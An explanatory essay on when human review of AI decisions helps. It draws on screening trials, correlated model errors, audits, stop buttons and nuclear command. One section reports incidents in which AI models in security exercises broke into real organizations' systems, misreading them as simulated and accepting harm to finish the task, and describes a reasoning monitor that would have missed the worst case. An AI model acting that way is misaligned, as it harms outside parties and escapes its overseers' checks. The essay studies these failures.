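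Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI (82 compared with 93), though that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

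The trial shows that a screening program can drop the second human reader for most women and find more cancers, if AI helps the first reader and picks out the mammograms that need a second. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and no group used AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the AI would have done as well without radiologists, or how much they added.

A British study partly fills the gap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms. The AI alone caught 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist. These figures can't be compared with the Swedish ones, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave them more time to discover missed cancers. The AI gave about 9 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer.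 When the researchers connected it to 12 working clinics, they had to reset the score at which it raised an alarm because the images differed from the earlier ones.

### Can mandatory review cost lives?

If a machine is more accurate alone than with a reviewer, a law that requires the reviewer makes some people worse off. In Chanda's experiment, giving doctors the final say added a net 36 errors in 736 answers, about 49 per 1,000. If that happened with real patients and even a few of the errors were serious, people would die because review was mandatory.

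Human review also takes up the time of scarce experts, so other patients wait while doctors confirm correct answers. Germany's screening program requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, and screening programs are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Most of those mammograms show no cancer. In a trial summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer over them.

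The case for dropping the doctor is weaker than these experiments suggest. They gave the doctor and the AI the same written description, which had already been prepared. A doctor on a ward can notice that a patient looks worse than the notes indicate, or ask a question nobody thought to ask. This extra information is the most likely reason for a doctor's mistakes to differ from the AI's, and a written test removes it.

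Still, that is a reason to have a doctor examine the patient, not to make a doctor approve every output. Requiring doctors to review everything is a poor use of their time when a less time-consuming arrangement would catch most of the same errors.

### Reviewing only some cases

A machine that is right 99 percent of the time overall may be able to flag its doubtful cases. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions and flags the 10,000 it rates least certain, which contain 800 of its 1,000 errors. If the reviewer from the first table checks only those, the reviewer corrects 400 errors and spoils 46 right decisions, leaving 646 errors. Reviewing everything would take ten times as many reviews and leave 995 errors, because in the 90,000 unflagged cases the reviewer would correct only 100 errors and spoil 449 right decisions.

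Selective review can therefore help even when the person and the machine are equally accurate overall, because the person only has to be better on the cases that are hard for the machine. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested this on environmental data. It predicted that review would improve accuracy if reviewers were right more than about 93 percent of the time, and the measured break-even point fell between 90 and 95 percent. If people can review only a fixed number of cases, they should get those with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the ones where the machine's confidence is lowest.

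Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI lab at Harvard, and his team found a similar reason to be selective, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Their AI was better than most of the 227 radiologists in a study of chest X-rays, yet its advice didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave it too little weight. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

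A machine can be wrong about a case without flagging it, so staff who review only flagged cases will miss some errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program. When the software flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed some unflagged ones.

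### Second opinions and audits

When a decision is important enough for a person to review every case, that person can decide before seeing the machine's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a simple version in which a person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. On six sets of real decisions, including medical diagnoses and political forecasts, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments.

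Suppose the first person, the machine and the second person are each wrong 10 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The first person and the machine are both wrong in 1 percent of cases and disagree in 18 percent. If the second person settles those disagreements and gets a tenth of them wrong, the final error rate is 2.8 percent. Disagreements are probably harder than average, but even if the second person gets 40 percent of them wrong, the final rate is 8.2 percent. At 50 percent, it is back to 10 percent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice and found that it worked better when the second person was average or good at the task, and worse when that person was weak.

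The human and the AI have to reach their judgments separately, and instructions alone may not ensure this. In Everett's trial, the AI that gave a second opinion had instructions to analyze the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. Withholding the answer until the AI has finished its analysis would be safer than telling the AI to ignore it until then.

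Audits take place after the decision, so the auditor can't make it worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between overseers who correct single outputs in real time and those who look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. If a hospital checks a random 1,000 of 100,000 decisions and the error rate is 1 percent, it should find about 10 errors. If a software update raises the rate to 3 percent, a sample of the same size should contain about 30, an increase large enough that the hospital would probably notice.

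An audit does not protect against a single catastrophe, because it comes after the harm is done and its sample has only a 1 percent chance of including the event. Actions that nobody can undo need a check beforehand, while audits suit errors that are frequent, small or reversible. Developers seem to have adopted prior checks more widely than audits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 20 percent logged or audited what their AI agents did.

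## What reasons for oversight remain when judgment is equal?

If a machine decides as well as a competent person in every situation tested, having people review each decision may add more errors than it removes. Companies and managers can also carry legal responsibility from outside the control loop. Three reasons for oversight would remain, because none of them requires people to be better judges than the machine. A fault in the machine can cause the same mistake at the same time everywhere it is used. A capable machine can pursue the wrong aim. Some decisions may also belong to people, however well a machine would make them.

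### One fault in a thousand hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each make one risky decision a day, and doctors and machines both get 1 percent of these decisions wrong. If the doctors err independently, about 10 hospitals make a mistake each day. If every hospital runs a copy of the same model, there could be no mistakes for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth, when all the copies meet a condition the model can't handle. Comparing average error rates would not reveal this difference, but it matters because neighboring hospitals could probably help 10 patients in trouble, while nobody could help 1,000 at once.

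Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

Faults that machines share justify human oversight only if people don't have the same faults and no machine could do the checking equally well. Copies of one model share their faults, but separately built machines might not.

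### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

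After each of the 27 programs had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

Some of the students had independently made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They warned that their result covered only one small application, and said that letting several programs vote could still help, though less than engineers had assumed.

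*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Agents from several companies produced 48 usable programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

Many of these programs made the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the radius should be 5, but the faulty method gives 13.

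Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

### Do AI models misjudge the same cases?

AI models also share errors of judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. As models approach human performance, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another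 model to catch.

Adding more models therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the correct models were often outvoted.

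Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

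Kohli estimated that comparable panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favors people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

There is a similar gap in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 60 percent chance will be off by the same amount whatever happens, even if 60 percent was the best possible forecast.

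### Is a person the better check?

Accuracy and independence both affect how useful a checker is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers wrongly accept the same false claim. It works for any yes-or-no decision:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. The correlations in this table are invented:

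| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation | Errors the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Different AI model | 1% | 0.5 | 505 |
| Person, equally accurate | 1% | 0.1 | 109 |
| Person, less accurate | 5% | 0.1 | 267 |

Even a person who makes five times as many mistakes would miss about half as many of the machine's errors as a different AI model would. But that person would also dispute about 4,700 correct decisions, and someone would have to resolve those disputes.

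Buying the second model from another company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in one test, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another version of the test, the correlation fell but that share rose slightly.

The earlier finding about mixed groups of doctors and AI models is fairly good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. In the same study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) looked at cases in which an AI model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five. Individual doctors named it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, depending on the model, although most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer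 ones may miss fewer diagnoses.

The main objection to relying on people is that AI models learn from human writing and may pick up human errors. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters misjudged much the same topics as the models later did. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five topics, so it could easily be a coincidence. Byun and Wilder's finding that people and models tend to be wrong in the same direction is better evidence.

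People are most useful as a check when they have information the machine lacks, like a doctor who can see the patient. A second machine with its own source of information can also be a good check, and it avoids the problem of people getting bored. If engineers can measure a quantity, such as an aircraft's height or the size of a payment, a simple device with a separate sensor is usually a better check than a person. A person is probably better at catching problems that nobody has thought to measure.

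### Capable systems with the wrong aim

A machine can be very good at reaching a goal that its operators would not have chosen. Oversight helps if tests can miss such a goal but people can recognize it from what the machine does, in time to stop or change the machine.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents involving its AI models gives some evidence of this problem. The models were doing security exercises and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

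In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. After studying the incidents more closely, it changed its view and concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight. The operators wanted them to solve the exercise without harming anyone outside it, but the models tried only to solve it. People share the blame because they set up the exercise wrongly and gave the models false information. But a model that is safe only when its instructions are correct needs someone who can stop it.

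The assessment also shows how an AI overseer can fail along with the system it watches. Anthropic tested a new automatic monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the most serious of the incidents the company studied in depth, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic corrected the models by changing how it trained them, not by approving their actions one by one. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain this improvement, but it is unsure how well the simulation predicts how the models would really behave.

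### Why keep a stop button that people use badly?

Human oversight can prevent a lot of harm even if people judge no better than the machine. They might stop it when it is working well and leave it running when it isn't, but a machine with the wrong aim keeps doing damage until somebody corrects it.

Suppose a company runs a system for 20 years, and the system does $1 million of damage a month if it has the wrong aim. The overseers have only a 10 percent chance of noticing the problem in any given month. If they stop the system when they notice, the damage lasts 10 months on average and costs $10 million, instead of $240 million over the full 20 years. Suppose the overseers also stop the system by mistake once a year, at a cost of $100,000 each time, or $2 million in all. The power to stop it is still worth having if the chance of a wrong aim is more than about 1 percent.

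Shutting a system down when someone doubts it works only if stopping is safe and causes little disruption. An airliner can't stop in midair, and a hospital can't switch off a ventilator just because someone doubts its settings. Such systems need a simpler backup that can take over.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a machine that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an action would do $10 of good, and a 40 percent chance that it would do $10 of harm. Acting without asking does $2 of good on average. If the machine lets a person decide, and the person is right 80 percent of the time, the average rises to $4. Deferring is better as long as the person is right more than 60 percent of the time.

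If a machine is 95 percent sure that its action is right, it has reason to defer only to a person who is right more than 95 percent of the time. A machine that was confident about the wrong aim would have little reason to defer, so designers have to make the stop control work whether or not the machine calculates that people should use it.

People can abuse the power to correct a machine. Someone who can change the aims of a system used in 1,000 hospitals can do more damage than any single doctor. That is a good reason to require two people for any change of aims and to keep a record of it. The rules for stopping the system can be looser, because stopping it usually does less harm.

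### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

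Petrov, whose story is often told to show why humans must control nuclear weapons, had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning as well. He improved safety by using information that the satellite system didn't have. A machine that judged as well as he did would also have known that five missiles were too few and would have checked the radar. The incident therefore supports the adaptability argument, but it gives no reason to keep a person in the loop once a machine judges as well as a person.

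In this case, though, nobody could show that a machine judges as well as a person. No nuclear-armed government has ever had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack, so there is no human record to compare it with. Testers would have to rely on war games, in which both people and machines may behave differently than in a real attack. The safety reason for human control of nuclear weapons is therefore likely to last a long time.

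### Who is entitled to decide?

If someone could prove that a machine was less likely than any president to mistake a false alarm for an attack, a person who cared only about preventing an accidental war should want the machine to decide. Anyone who still wanted the president to decide would have to believe that the choice belongs to a human being.

Many people hold this view about less terrible decisions. A patient may refuse an operation even if a machine correctly predicts it would add ten years to their life. Nobody would cancel an election because a computer could predict the result perfectly, since voting is how citizens give a government the right to rule.

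This reasoning is harder to apply to nuclear war. Most people who would die never consented to the president's decision either, and those in other countries had no vote. Citizens could also pass a law giving a machine the authority to launch, just as governments now let computers destroy stray rockets.

Both points show that people can consent to a machine making the final decision, but they must be able to choose who or what decides and to change their minds later. A nuclear launch is an exception because it would be too late to withdraw the machine's authority once it had launched the weapons. That is a strong reason to have a human leader approve the launch itself, even though the leader has only a weak claim to speak for the victims.

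Governments have not explained which reason they rely on. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

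The sentence directly follows one about the risks of AI, which suggests that safety was the concern. But it makes no exception for a machine that proves safer than people, which fits better with reading it as a claim about authority. Leaders also have an obvious interest in keeping the decision for themselves.

Two years later, the countries extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to only buying the software.

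### Approval, a stop button or control of the goals?

The three reasons require different kinds of oversight:

| Reason | Approve each action? | Be able to halt the system? | Control its goals and where it is used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared faults | Only if a single error could be catastrophic and no other independent check exists | Yes, everywhere at once | Yes, to avoid using one model for everything |
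| Wrong aims | Only for actions that nobody can undo | Yes | Yes |
| Consent | Only if the decision belongs to a particular person, or nobody could withdraw the machine's authority afterwards | Yes | Yes |

None of the remaining reasons justifies having a person approve every routine decision. David Mindell, the historian of Apollo's computers, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that automation moves human control to other people, places and times instead of removing it. For example, the engineers who write an autopilot's rules are controlling flights that will take place years later.

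People who think overseers make outcomes worse because they are slow or badly informed are often right about single actions. If a computer infection doubles every minute, one infected machine becomes about 1,000 in the ten minutes an overseer takes to approve a response. But the same overseer could spend a month beforehand deciding which machines the software may disconnect, and another month afterward studying what it did.

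In military uses of AI, human approval can become empty even when there is time for it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander who asks an AI agent to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent chooses which sensors to use and which conflicting reports to believe. The commander still gives the order, but the agent has already made most of the judgments behind it. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't currently justify using such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles when lives are at stake.

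Commanders have always relied on staff officers to sift reports for them, so this objection may count against human staff as well. But a commander can question those officers and usually knows some of their strengths and weaknesses. An agent would need to let the commander see which reports it had rejected and why, and the commander would need time to review them.

One weakness of moving control to designers is that the people subject to their rules may not know what those rules are. Boeing's engineers set the rules for MCAS long before the two crashes, and the pilots didn't know about them. For safety, it may be enough that the designers are competent and can correct their mistakes. If the concern is consent, it also matters who the designers are, because a company's engineers may be excellent judges of how an AI system should treat the public even though the public never chose them.
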